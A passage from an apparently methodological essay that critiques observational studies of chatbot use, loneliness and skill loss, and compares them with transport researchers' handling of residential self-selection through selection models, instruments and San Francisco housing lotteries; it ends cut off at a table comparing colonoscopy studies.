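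A bad spell in someone's life could produce the result on the single question. Suppose someone sliding into depression feels only slightly isolated at the first survey, is talking to a chatbot in the evenings by the second, and feels very isolated by the third. Their chatbot use comes before the worst of their loneliness, but depression caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including breakups, moves and becoming a parent, and found that these did not predict greater chatbot use. This makes a sudden event a less likely explanation, but a gradual decline isn't an event people would report.

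Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether people left because they felt better or worse. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is fairly well supported, because it appeared on both measures. It also strengthens the suspicion that reverse causation explains part of the gap in one-off surveys such as the German one. Their evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is suggestive but, given the critique, does not establish causation.

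Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who had previously run a one-time survey of Character.AI users, surveyed 1,182 users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they did so for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. They conclude that sustained use of this kind predicts lower wellbeing because it goes with less time spent with other people.

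The panel gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for their earlier wellbeing and later use. The direct coefficient was −0.03 (p = 0.51), and the results for companionship and self-disclosure were similar. Zhang and colleagues found only an indirect association, which they calculated by multiplying the link between earlier and later use by the link between later use and later wellbeing. The indirect figures were also small, at −0.02 to −0.03.

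The same survey measured later use and later wellbeing, so the second link does not show which came first. Someone who lost a job in the eleventh month might both chat more and feel worse in the twelfth, and many such events can happen in a year. The follow-up survey also measured time spent with other people so, as in the earlier Character.AI survey, it is unclear whether chatbot use or the lack of company came first. Only 37% of the original participants answered the follow-up.

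In the study, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using them, and later used them more for companionship. This persistence makes long-term effects worth studying, but the results do not support the claim that companion chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing friends.

A larger panel weakens the case for harm further. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, from conversation to translation. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier than those who did not, and their loneliness was associated with lower wellbeing. The analysis of changes over the six months did not show this pattern.

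The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. Self-selection would explain the results at least as well. If lonely people are more likely to ask ChatGPT for advice, those who ask will be lonelier at any one time, but changes in advice-seeking will not be linked to changes in loneliness. Six months may also be too short to detect a slow effect, so the null result does not prove that asking a chatbot for advice is harmless.

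In the Japanese panel, using ChatGPT for programming was associated with declining wellbeing, and loneliness did not explain this. A demanding project at work could lead people both to use ChatGPT more for programming and to feel worse. The study also examined seven uses. If none had any effect, seven independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one. The programming result is therefore weak evidence of harm, while the advice-seeking result is a reason not to treat one-off surveys of loneliness as evidence of an effect.

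### Chatbot messages and exam marks

Studies of skill can use better records than questionnaires. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied an undergraduate course in mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. Students could use a chatbot that was instructed not to give away complete proof steps but often did when pressed. They could also use a separate tool that commented on a proof only after they had attempted it. The researchers counted how often each student used the two tools between the second and third midterm exams, both taken without AI.

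Among 148 students, those who sent 100 more messages to the chatbot scored about 3 points lower on the third exam, on average, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 6 points lower. This is after adjustment for second exam scores, use of the feedback tool, and *self-efficacy*, meaning how confident students were of doing well in the course.

The design counts messages sent before the exam and adjusts for an earlier test of the same kind of skill. But less confident students used the chatbot more. Among students with the same score on the second exam, those one point higher on the seven-point confidence scale sent 39% fewer messages.

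The researchers measured students' confidence after the first midterm, where the average mark was about 85, but not after the second, where it was about 71. Some students must have lost confidence after the second midterm. In the same analysis, each extra point of confidence was associated with 4.2 more points on the third exam. If students who sent 100 more messages had lost about 0.7 points more confidence since the survey, that alone could account for the 3-point difference. Students who fell ill or got behind between the exams would also be likely to send more messages and do worse.

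The size of the association depends on how the analysis treats message counts. The main analysis assumes that scores fall by the same amount with each message. An alternative analysis that gives less weight to very high counts implies that a student who sent 100 messages would score about 7 points lower than one who sent none, compared with 3 points in the main analysis. Both estimates are negative, but neither reliably measures how much scores change per message.

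Less confident students also used the feedback tool more, but its use was not associated with lower scores. If low confidence alone explained the lower scores among chatbot users, heavier users of the feedback tool should have scored lower too. Chen and colleagues think the chatbot let students get steps they had not worked out themselves, whereas the feedback tool required an attempt. But students who submit an attempt have already done some of the work and may be more diligent.

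Earlier in the course, the researchers had given a randomly chosen half of the students early access to both tools, and found no significant difference on the next exam. The association between messages and marks is better evidence than a one-off survey, and it justifies testing whether chatbots that supply proof steps impede learning, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how a message affects a student's score.

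### Programmers who practise as if with AI

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on problems and compete for chess-style ratings. The records run from 2018 to 2025, covering several years either side of ChatGPT's release. Because they do not show who used AI, Yao looked for a pattern of practice that AI might produce, in which users solve more problems at the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

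Most of the users had no link to the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, two elite contests that ban AI. Among these users, an AI-like pattern one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. Among users linked to the contests, there was no significant association.

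This comparison is between different people, even though it uses years of records. Yao adjusted for each user's earlier rating, but users who practise in an AI-like way may also differ in ambition or spare time. Yao also measured the pattern and the later rating over the same three years, so a slowdown in progress could have come before the AI-like pattern. Comparing each user with their own past is more revealing, and users who shifted towards that pattern did not gain significantly less than users who did not.

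The users who shifted most towards the pattern did not gain less, as they should have if the pattern reflects AI use and AI use slows learning for most people. Yao suggests that some users may let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise better, and that the two effects could cancel out across the website. Qualifying rounds that ban AI would then remove the people who depend on it. Consistent with this, among collegiate contestants who started competing after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, appeared in 2021, those who shifted more towards the pattern were on higher-scoring teams. The difference was about 0.16 problems per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8 solved, based on 67 people.

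The pattern may not be a reliable sign of AI use, however. Users who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT was released, practised in much the same way as later users did at the same stage of their careers. The difference between users who joined before 2019 and those who joined after Copilot was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to help, and absent on the easiest ones. Yao concludes that AI alone does not explain the change in practice.

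The panel also lost users unevenly. Yao's analysis of ratings kept only users who continued to practise after ChatGPT's release, which excluded 43% of those linked to elite contests and 34% of the others. With looser inclusion rules, the AI-like pattern was associated with smaller gains among elite users too. The contrast between the two groups may therefore depend partly on which users stayed.

A bad spell could matter here too, since a programmer who loses interest may both practise less carefully and stop improving. Yao adjusted for how much users practised, and the contrast between the groups did not change. Yao also notes that a loss of interest should have made users who shifted towards the pattern gain less. The larger problem is that nobody observed whether the programmers used AI. The study supports a link between a style of practice and slower progress among some programmers, but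 it does not support the claim that AI caused the slower progress.

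## How transport researchers handle preferences nobody measured

Most travel surveys question people once and rarely ask about attitudes, so the adjustments described so far often leave out preferences. Researchers with only such a survey can try to infer preferences from the choices people made, which takes strong assumptions, or look for situations in which something other than preference decided where people live.

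### Inferring a preference from a surprising choice

Suppose large, well-off households usually live in the suburbs. A low earner who lives alone in a suburb probably has a reason that the survey didn't measure, such as a love of driving. If people like this drive more than their circumstances suggest, and typical suburban families do not, the unmeasured reason probably affects both where they live and how much they drive.

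A *selection model* puts this argument into equations. Zhou and Kockelman (2008), in *Self-Selection in Home Choice*, applied one to 1,903 households in and around Austin, Texas, and counted rural areas as suburbs:

pull of the suburbs = θ × Z + u

miles driven in a suburb = β₁ × X + ε₁

miles driven in the city = β₀ × X + ε₀

Z stands for measured characteristics that affect where a household lives, here its size, its income and the age of its head, and u stands for all the unmeasured reasons. A household lives in the suburbs if the pull is above zero. X stands for measured characteristics that affect driving, such as the number of workers and cars. Nobody can observe a household in both places at once, so each household supplies data for only one of the two driving equations.

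Ordinary regression goes wrong if u is related to ε₁ or ε₀. A selection model allows these errors to correlate and estimates how strongly they do. To do this, the researcher needs the average value of u among people who live in the suburbs. It is above zero, because many people with a low u live in the city. If u follows the normal bell curve, the average is a quantity called the *inverse Mills ratio*:

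average u among suburban residents = φ(θZ) / Φ(θZ)

Φ(θZ) is the probability that a household with these characteristics lives in the suburbs, and φ(θZ) is the height of the bell curve at θZ. The less likely a suburban household was to live there, the stronger its unmeasured reasons for doing so must have been.

| Probability of living in the suburbs | Average unmeasured pull among households that do (standard deviations) |
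|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.35 |

The researcher estimates θ from the choice of home, calculates the ratio for every household, and adds it to the driving regression. City households get an equivalent negative term. If the coefficient on the ratio is 10 miles, unmeasured preferences account for 14 miles of daily driving for a suburban household that was unlikely to live there, and 3.5 miles for one that was likely to. With this term included, β₁ and β₀ describe how much a typical household would drive in each place.

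The model also needs at least one variable that affects where people live but has no other effect on their travel. Zhou and Kockelman used the age of the head of the household, because nothing else in the survey seemed suitable. But older people may drive less wherever they live, and an effect of age would then show up as an effect of hidden preferences. Without such a variable, the estimates become unreliable. Bhat and Eluru (2009), in *A Copula-Based Approach to Accommodate Residential Self-Selection Effects in Travel Behavior Modeling*, point out that the correction term is close to a straight line over much of its range. The term therefore nearly duplicates the household characteristics already in the regression.

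### Whose behaviour would change

A selection model predicts how much each household would drive in each kind of place, so researchers can calculate the effect for different groups. The average treatment effect covers everybody, the *effect on the exposed* covers people who chose the exposure, and the *effect on the unexposed* covers people who did not.

In the earlier example, where AI lowered weak students' scores by 5 points and strong students' by 1 point, the average effect was −3 across all students and −4.2 among users. Only 20% of non-users are weak, so the effect on non-users would be −1.8. To evaluate a policy, researchers need the effect on the people whose behaviour it would change.

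| What the college is considering | Whose scores would change | Effect per student |
|---|---|---|
| Banning AI | Current users | 4.2 points gained |
| Requiring everyone to use AI | Current non-users | 1.8 points lost |
| Choosing between a ban and compulsory use for next year's students | Everyone | 3 points lost with compulsory use |

Planners have to make the same distinction. Mokhtarian and van Herick prefer the average effect for large-scale building, but suggest using the effect on the exposed for a particular new development, since most of its residents will have sought it out. The effect on the unexposed would better describe people who end up in such a place without looking for one.

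### What selection models found

Transport researchers have mostly used these models to estimate how much of a gap in driving comes from self-selection. The remaining shares given earlier imply that self-selection accounts for 24% of the gap in Cao's 2009 study and 17% in Bhat and Eluru's. In Zhou and Kockelman's, it accounts for 42% when the extra variable is age and 10% when it is the number of visitors.

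Zhou and Kockelman, and Cao, got these figures by dividing the average effect by the effect on suburban households and subtracting the result from 100%. Dividing by the raw gap gives different answers, because the raw gap includes both the effect on suburban households and the difference that would exist if everyone lived in the same kind of place. If suburban households respond to the suburbs more strongly than other people would, the effect on them will be larger than the average effect, but all of it will still be an effect of the suburbs.

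| | Average effect (miles) | Effect on suburban households (miles) | Raw gap (miles) | Average effect ÷ effect on suburban households | Average effect ÷ raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Kockelman, using age | 17.0 a day | 29.2 | 24.0 | 58% | 71% |
| Zhou and Kockelman, using visitors | 20.2 a day | 22.5 | 24.0 | 90% | 84% |
| Cao | 25.8 a week | 33.8 | – | 76% | – |
| Bhat and Eluru | 21.4 a day | 41.8 | 31 | 51% | 69% |

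Bhat and Eluru's own figure of 17% uses the average over both groups of households, 25.6 miles. That average is correct only if about 78% of the households lived in conventional, car-oriented neighbourhoods, but they describe the sample as 66% conventional. With 66%, the average would be about 17 miles and the remaining share would be about 125% instead of 83%.

Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Zhou and Kockelman's estimated effect on suburban households, 29.2 miles a day, is larger than the raw gap of 24.0. If everyone lived in the city, then, today's suburban households would drive about 5 miles a day less than today's city households, even though they have more workers and more cars. Bhat and Eluru's model implies that households in dense neighbourhoods, which drive about 37 miles a day, would drive 31 miles less if they moved to conventional neighbourhoods. They suggest that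 people who choose dense neighbourhoods may be unusually comfortable driving in heavy traffic, but this could hardly explain such a large fall.

The evidence for hidden preferences in Austin is also weak. Most of the difference between 17.0 and 29.2 miles comes from the two correction terms, and neither was statistically significant.

Bhat and Eluru also tested the usual model's bell-curve assumption, that the unmeasured pull of a neighbourhood and the unmeasured taste for driving are related in a symmetrical, straight-line way. Under that assumption, they found no self-selection and a neighbourhood effect of only about half a mile a day. They then tried other shapes for the relationship using *copulas*, functions that join two separate distributions into one. The best-fitting shape gave an average effect of 21.4 miles a day, more than a third of average daily driving. Both versions used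 the same 3,696 households, so the difference came entirely from the choice of shape. The better fit is a reason to prefer the second estimate, but nobody can check the shape directly because it describes things the survey did not measure.

### Modelling home and travel as one choice

In *joint choice models*, the researcher estimates the probability that a household picks a particular combination of home and way of travelling, such as a dense area, no car and frequent walking, and allows unmeasured tastes to influence all these choices at once. Salon's 2006 study of 4,382 New York City residents, which Mokhtarian and Cao describe, compared how much walking would change with density if people could move in response and if they had to stay where they were. The difference, which comes from people sorting themselves into neighbourhoods, was between a third and a half of the total change.

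Bhat and Guo developed a model in which the same unmeasured factors can affect both where people live and whether they own a car. Pinjari, Pendyala and colleagues (2007) extended it to how people commute in *Modeling Residential Sorting Effects to Understand the Impact of the Built Environment*. They found that people sorted into neighbourhoods by both measured and unmeasured traits, but that the neighbourhood still affected how they commuted. These models cannot show whether the choice of home influences travel or the reverse, because they treat the two as simultaneous. This is a bigger drawback for homes, which people choose years before most of their trips, than it would be for a student who decides to start an essay and open a chatbot in the same minute.

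### Using an outside influence

An *instrument* is an outside influence that changes exposure and affects the outcome in no other way. Mokhtarian and Cao say it must be strongly related to the exposure (*relevance*) and unrelated to the unmeasured influences on the outcome (*exogeneity*). The researcher predicts each person's exposure from the instrument and uses the prediction in place of the actual exposure. The prediction contains only the part of the exposure that came from outside, so people's own preferences don't influence it.

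Suppose a fault in a university's network blocks chatbots in half of its halls of residence for a term, and chance alone decides which half. In the unaffected halls, 70% of students use AI for their coursework and the average exam score is 60.0. In the affected halls, 30% find a way to use it and the average is 61.2. The fault has cut AI use by 40 percentage points and raised scores by 1.2 points:

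effect of use = (61.2 − 60.0) / (0.30 − 0.70) = 1.2 / −0.4 = −3 points

The division is needed because the fault changed AI use for only some students. Of every 100 students in the affected halls, 30 used AI despite the block and 30 would not have used it anyway. If the fault did not affect these 60 in some other way, their scores are the same as they would have been without the fault. The extra 120 points per 100 students must therefore come from the other 40, who gained an average of 3 points each by not using AI.

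The result applies only to those 40. Economists call it the *local average treatment effect*, the average effect on people whose exposure the instrument changed. The 30 students who got round the block may depend on AI most and lose more than 3 points, or they may be skilled users who lose nothing. The calculation also assumes that nobody started using AI because of the block.

Exogeneity would fail if the fault also blocked video streaming and students slept more as a result. Their scores would rise because of the extra sleep, but the calculation would count the whole rise as an effect of AI. Researchers cannot detect this from a single ratio, so they have to argue from what they know about the event.

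A *weak instrument* changes exposure only slightly, which magnifies any such error. Suppose the affected halls happened to have slightly better students, who raised the average score by 0.2 points. If the fault cut use by 40 percentage points, the estimated loss would be 1.4/0.4, or 3.5 points, close to the true loss of 3. If it cut use by only 4 percentage points, the true effect would add 0.12 points to the average score and the better students another 0.2, so the estimated loss would be 0.32/0.04, or 8 points.

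Mokhtarian and Cao list other problems with weak instruments. The estimates can be so imprecise that researchers miss a real effect. In small samples they are also biased in the same direction as ordinary regression, so they can seem to confirm the result the researcher doubted. They can even appear strongly significant when the true effect is zero. Researchers often check an instrument with an F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts exposure. Mokhtarian and Cao cite a study that found values below 5 are a problem even in samples of several hundred thousand people.

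Good instruments for neighbourhoods are rare. Self-selection is a serious problem only when preferences strongly influence where people live, and then a variable unrelated to those preferences will usually explain little about where they live. This may be why studies using instruments have had mixed results. Boarnet and Sarmiento concluded in 1998 that their evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim that neighbourhood design changes travel, while Greenwald and Boarnet found in 2001 that neighbourhoods affect how often people walk for purposes other than work.

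### Homes by lottery

San Francisco's lotteries for below-market homes are close to an ideal instrument. The city requires most new developments with ten or more homes to offer some at reduced prices. Entering a lottery is free. In 2019, a two-person household could generally qualify with an income of up to $118,200. The city gives each entrant a random rank and offers homes in that order within each priority group, such as tenants who have lost their homes through no fault of their own.

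A random draw does not rule out self-selection by itself, because people may enter only the lotteries for buildings they like. A household with two cars, for example, might skip every building without parking. Millard-Ball and colleagues checked for this using all 107,310 applications to 59 lotteries held between July 2015 and June 2018. They took the first building a household applied for as a sign of what it wanted, then tested whether the household was more likely to skip later lotteries for buildings unlike that one.

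Households skipped 78% of the lotteries open to them, but parking and walkability had little effect on which ones they skipped. A difference of one standard deviation in parking, or 0.43 spaces per home, raised the chance of skipping by only half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. A similar difference in walkability raised it by 1.4 points, which was significant but small. Households had little reason to be selective about rented homes, since only 1.2% of applications succeeded, but more reason when buying, where 12% did.

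In June 2019 the researchers sent a short questionnaire to the residents of 2,654 homes in 197 developments and received 779 replies. Residents of buildings with more parking or better transit were no more likely to reply than others. In buildings with no parking, 38% of households owned a car, compared with more than 81% in buildings with at least one space per home.

| Outcome | With 0.43 more parking spaces per home | With transit one standard deviation better |
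|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | 12 percentage points higher | 4 points lower |
| Driving alone (four-point frequency scale) | 0.20 higher | 0.15 lower |
| Using transit (same scale) | 0.24 lower | 0.10 higher, borderline significance |
| Commuting by car | 7 percentage points higher | 9 points lower |
| Commuting by transit | 7 percentage points lower | No change |

More parking also meant less walking, and residents of more walkable areas walked more. Parking had no detectable effect on whether people worked full-time, although a common argument for parking is that people need cars to reach jobs. But 87% of those in or looking for work or study already worked full-time, so there was little room for an effect.

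These are effects of living in a building with parking, whether or not the household used a space. In the application records, the city offered spaces to 76% of successful applicants, and only 28% of those offered one accepted. Spaces in rented buildings cost between $100 and $350 a month. The effect on households that took a space could therefore be larger than the figures in the table, just as the effect on the 40 students was larger than the average difference between halls.

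Millard-Ball and colleagues conclude that parking in the building matters more than access to transit. That may be true only in a city like San Francisco, where almost everyone in the sample had excellent transit. Transit scores averaged 9.8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the study could not compare good service with poor service. The researchers also estimate that improving transit from the level of an outer neighbourhood to the city's median would move 6.5% of commuters from cars to transit, but this estimate appears to rest on a coefficient that was not statistically significant.

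The evidence that homes were assigned at random is strong but incomplete. Only 45 of the lotteries in the test were for buildings in the survey, and some of the surveyed homes date from the 1990s. The test also covers only applications, so it could not detect winners who turned down a home because it had no parking, or who moved in and later left. In either case, buildings without parking would end up with more residents who never wanted a car. Adjusting for income, household size and similar characteristics barely changed the parking estimates, which is reassuring, but the survey did not ask about attitudes to driving.

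The results also reveal a weakness in the selection models of Austin and the Bay Area. Those models held the number of cars constant, so if people's homes affect whether they own cars, the models left out one of the main ways a neighbourhood can affect driving.

### Resettled families and new tram lines

In *Revisiting built environment and travel behavior*, Liu and Ding (2024) used a different kind of outside decision, the resettlement of Beijing families who had little say in where they lived. They studied these families alongside households in commercial housing, and estimated that the built environment contributed about 64% to how far households drove and self-selection less than 2%.

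Those percentages probably measure how much each group of variables helps to predict driving, so they cannot be compared with the shares of a gap that remain in the selection studies. The result also looks very different from the estimate for Jinan, where self-selection accounted for about 40% of the difference in driving. Part of the contrast may come from differences between the families, since the neighbourhood affected driving differently in resettled households and in households that had bought on the market. Families that did not choose their homes may also differ from buyers in income, age or distance from their old jobs, which a lottery would have balanced.

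Researchers can also study what happens when a place changes around its residents, such as when a city opens a tram line. *Residential self-selection in quasi-experimental and natural experimental studies* (Heinen, van Wee and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 33 studies of neighbourhoods and physical activity. The 20 studies that relied on statistical adjustment generally found an association, but the 13 that examined an actual change found weaker and sometimes contradictory results. Adjustment may leave self-selection in the estimates, or the studies of actual changes may have missed real effects because such studies tend to be small.

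Self-selection can still affect these studies if people move house during the study. Someone who likes trams may move closer to the new line, and a researcher who compares travel before and after would credit the line with trips that this person was already inclined to make. Heinen and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without the people who moved.

### What a lottery cannot show

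Housing lotteries provide no evidence about people who would never enter one. About two-thirds of San Francisco's successful applicants were in the priority group for people who already lived or worked in the city, and every applicant was willing to live there. The data exclude households with incomes above the limit and families who would not consider leaving a distant suburb. To estimate what would happen if one of those families moved to a flat without parking, a city would need the effect on the unexposed, which the lottery cannot provide.

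A lottery also assigns all of a building's features together. Buildings with less parking tend to be in areas with better transit, and those areas are mostly the more walkable ones. Random assignment makes the residents comparable but does not separate these features, so the researchers still had to use regression to estimate the effect of each.

The San Francisco study had no comparison group of similar households that chose their own homes. It therefore shows that buildings affect travel, but not how much of the gap between ordinary neighbourhoods comes from self-selection. To estimate that, researchers would need to ask the same questions of people housed by lottery and similar people who chose their homes.

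A lottery also doesn't show the full effect of changing a city's rules for everyone. If San Francisco stopped building parking altogether, street parking would become scarcer, and bus services might improve as more people used them. Neither happens when a few hundred households move into scattered buildings. Trials that give chatbots to a few classes have the same limitation, because employers and teachers may change what they expect once every student has one.

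## AI studies that use changes nobody chose

San Francisco's housing lotteries were good evidence because chance, rather than a household's liking for cars, largely decided who lived in a building with parking. The nearest equivalents for AI are events that change many people's access at once, such as a product release, a national ban, an outage, or an employer giving a tool to some staff before others. Like any instrument, such an event must change how much people use AI and must not affect the outcome in any other way.

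| Event | Does it change use enough? | How else could it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a product | Probably, but for almost everyone at once, so few people remain to compare with | Through anything else that changed in the same years, such as teaching or grading |
| National ban | Partly, since people can disguise their location or switch to another chatbot | Through publicity about the ban |
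| Outage | Yes, but usually for hours | Through other services that fail at the same time |
| Staggered rollout | Only if people still waiting cannot get a similar tool elsewhere | Through training or reorganised work, or because managers choose who goes first |

### Bans, outages and rollouts

Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy and lifted the ban four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used public activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. It reports that access to ChatGPT raised output by 6.4%, knowledge sharing (such as reviewing other people's code) by 9.6%, and "skill acquisition" by 8.4%.

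These are averages over all the Italian programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If 30% of them used it in early 2023, the output figure would imply an effect of about 21% on each user, which is large for a tool that people could still reach through a VPN. The knowledge-sharing result is also odd, because the baseline is the eight weeks before the ban, when Italians already had ChatGPT. Restoring access should have returned them to that level, not raised them above it. Something else may have changed in Italy, perhaps because the ban made more people curious about ChatGPT.

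"Skill acquisition" here means using a programming language for the first time. A programmer can do that by asking ChatGPT to write the code, so a fall in this measure during the ban may show only that people could no longer get that help.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban over a few days, using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italians produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Bonabi and colleagues, who followed people for 16 weeks, found instead that access to ChatGPT increased novices' output the most. Neither study tested programmers' unassisted skill.

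Output with a tool is a poor measure of unassisted skill. Suppose two programmers each finished 10 tasks a week before they started using ChatGPT. After a year, one finishes 12 with it but could finish only 9 alone. The other finishes 16 with it and could finish 12 alone. Banning ChatGPT would cut each programmer's output by a quarter, although one has lost skill and the other has gained it. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what each could do before using ChatGPT.

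Outages are even less suited to studying skill, because people can't gain or lose much of it in a few hours. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who had to do without their assistants. Diaries can record how people cope and feel, but they do not test ability. The paper also cites the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, which disrupted many major online services at once, so a bad day's work could have had several causes.

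Staggered rollouts, in which some groups get a tool before others, can last long enough for skill to change. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from the United States, Britain and Canada, where a petition website had added an AI writing tool, with petitions from Australia. The tool changed the wording of petitions but not their success. The researchers did not test whether petitioners became better or worse writers, and Australians could have used ChatGPT anyway.

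Researchers studying ChatGPT's release cannot compare people who got it with people who did not, so they compare tasks. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where AI can easily do the work with courses where it cannot, before and after the autumn of 2022. According to the paper, instructors also changed their policies and grading after the release. Like the programmers' output, grades for work done with AI do not measure what students can do alone.

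### Maths problems before and after ChatGPT

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used much better data, from 3.2 million attempts at learning problems between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. ALEKS added no AI tutoring in this period, so any effect of AI had to come from outside tools.

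Their model is a version of difference-in-differences:

log of study time = topic + quarter + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT's release) + error

The topic term removes lasting differences between topics, and the quarter term removes anything that affects all problems equally, such as a weaker intake of students. The remaining term, β, is the extra change in time spent on word problems each quarter.

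For college students, β was −0.028, or about 2.8% less time per quarter, which adds up to 26.9% over eleven quarters. Time fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Time on graph problems stayed stable. Older students do more work unsupervised, so we would expect this pattern if students were using chatbots.

Before ChatGPT, the time college and high-school students spent on word problems was rising slightly each quarter relative to graph problems. Allowing for that trend makes the estimated falls after ChatGPT larger, at about 36% for college students and 37% for high-school students. All the versions of the estimate show a fall, but its size depends on the assumed shape of the change. For college students, a single immediate drop gives 10%, and a curve that steepens over time gives 42%.

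Rismanchian and colleagues then studied a placement test that over 400 American colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. To measure knowledge, the researchers used only the one in 30 questions that do not depend on a student's earlier answers.

| Word problems compared with graph problems, after eleven quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
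|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | No change | 11.6% less |
| Odds of a correct answer | 25% lower | 85% higher |

If 60% of students would otherwise have answered a question correctly, 25% lower odds would reduce that to about 53%. The confidence interval runs from about 46% to just under 60%, so the loss could be large or close to nothing. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, far fewer than the millions behind the timing results. A model with a single drop after ChatGPT's release gives an 18% fall in odds, just short of statistical significance.

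Two separate causes could together lower supervised results and raise unsupervised ones, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could do both. If students who missed school during the pandemic read less well when they reached college, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while students tested at home could still use AI to do better. The rise in unsupervised results is therefore strong evidence that students use AI during tests, but it does not explain why supervised results fell. Two findings count against the pandemic explanation. Supervised students did not take longer over word problems, and their results on these problems were not already falling before ChatGPT. However, the test results go back only to mid-2020, so a slow decline would have been hard to detect.

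The study-time data and the placement data also cover different students, and nobody observed who used AI, so researchers cannot divide the fall in scores by the rise in use, as with the university network fault described earlier, to estimate the effect on each user. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though a finding of less learning on its platform wouldn't obviously benefit the company.

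The critique does not overturn the finding that students now spend less time on problems a chatbot can solve. It is plausible but not established that they know less as a result, though the evidence for this is stronger than in most studies of skill outside randomised trials.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors' skill at finding growths in the colon. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so doctors did not choose when to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

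The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The random dates make "on" days comparable with "off" days, but not the months before AI with the months after. No centre went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

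Workload is one possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or hurried. But these figures include only diagnostic procedures. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

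The suspension changed which patients came, which is a more serious problem. Later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they adjusted for age only by whether patients were over or under 60. They did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

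The E-value for the adjusted result is about 2. To explain the whole fall, an unmeasured trait that doubled the chance of an adenoma would have to be twice as common among the earlier patients. At the weak end of the confidence interval, both figures fall to 1.4. Either shift would be bigger than the change in the share of men, which went from 38% to 45%, but it is possible when a national programme has just closed.

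The results from days when the AI was on also suggest that something besides skill changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, less than the 28.4% they had found before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become worse even with the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

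Changes in which doctors were on duty explain little of the fall in adenoma detection. Surgeons, who found fewer adenomas than physicians, did a smaller share of the later procedures, which should have raised the average. But five women doctors, who did about a quarter of the procedures, account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped by 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant. If AI affected doctors in general, the fall should not be so concentrated in five people.

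Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain why rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. It cannot easily explain why rates fell at all four centres, since nobody had picked the centres for their high rates.

Even if the effect is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the effect "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and attend to other things. In a reply, the Polish researchers described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

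Two other studies did not find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms.

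| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
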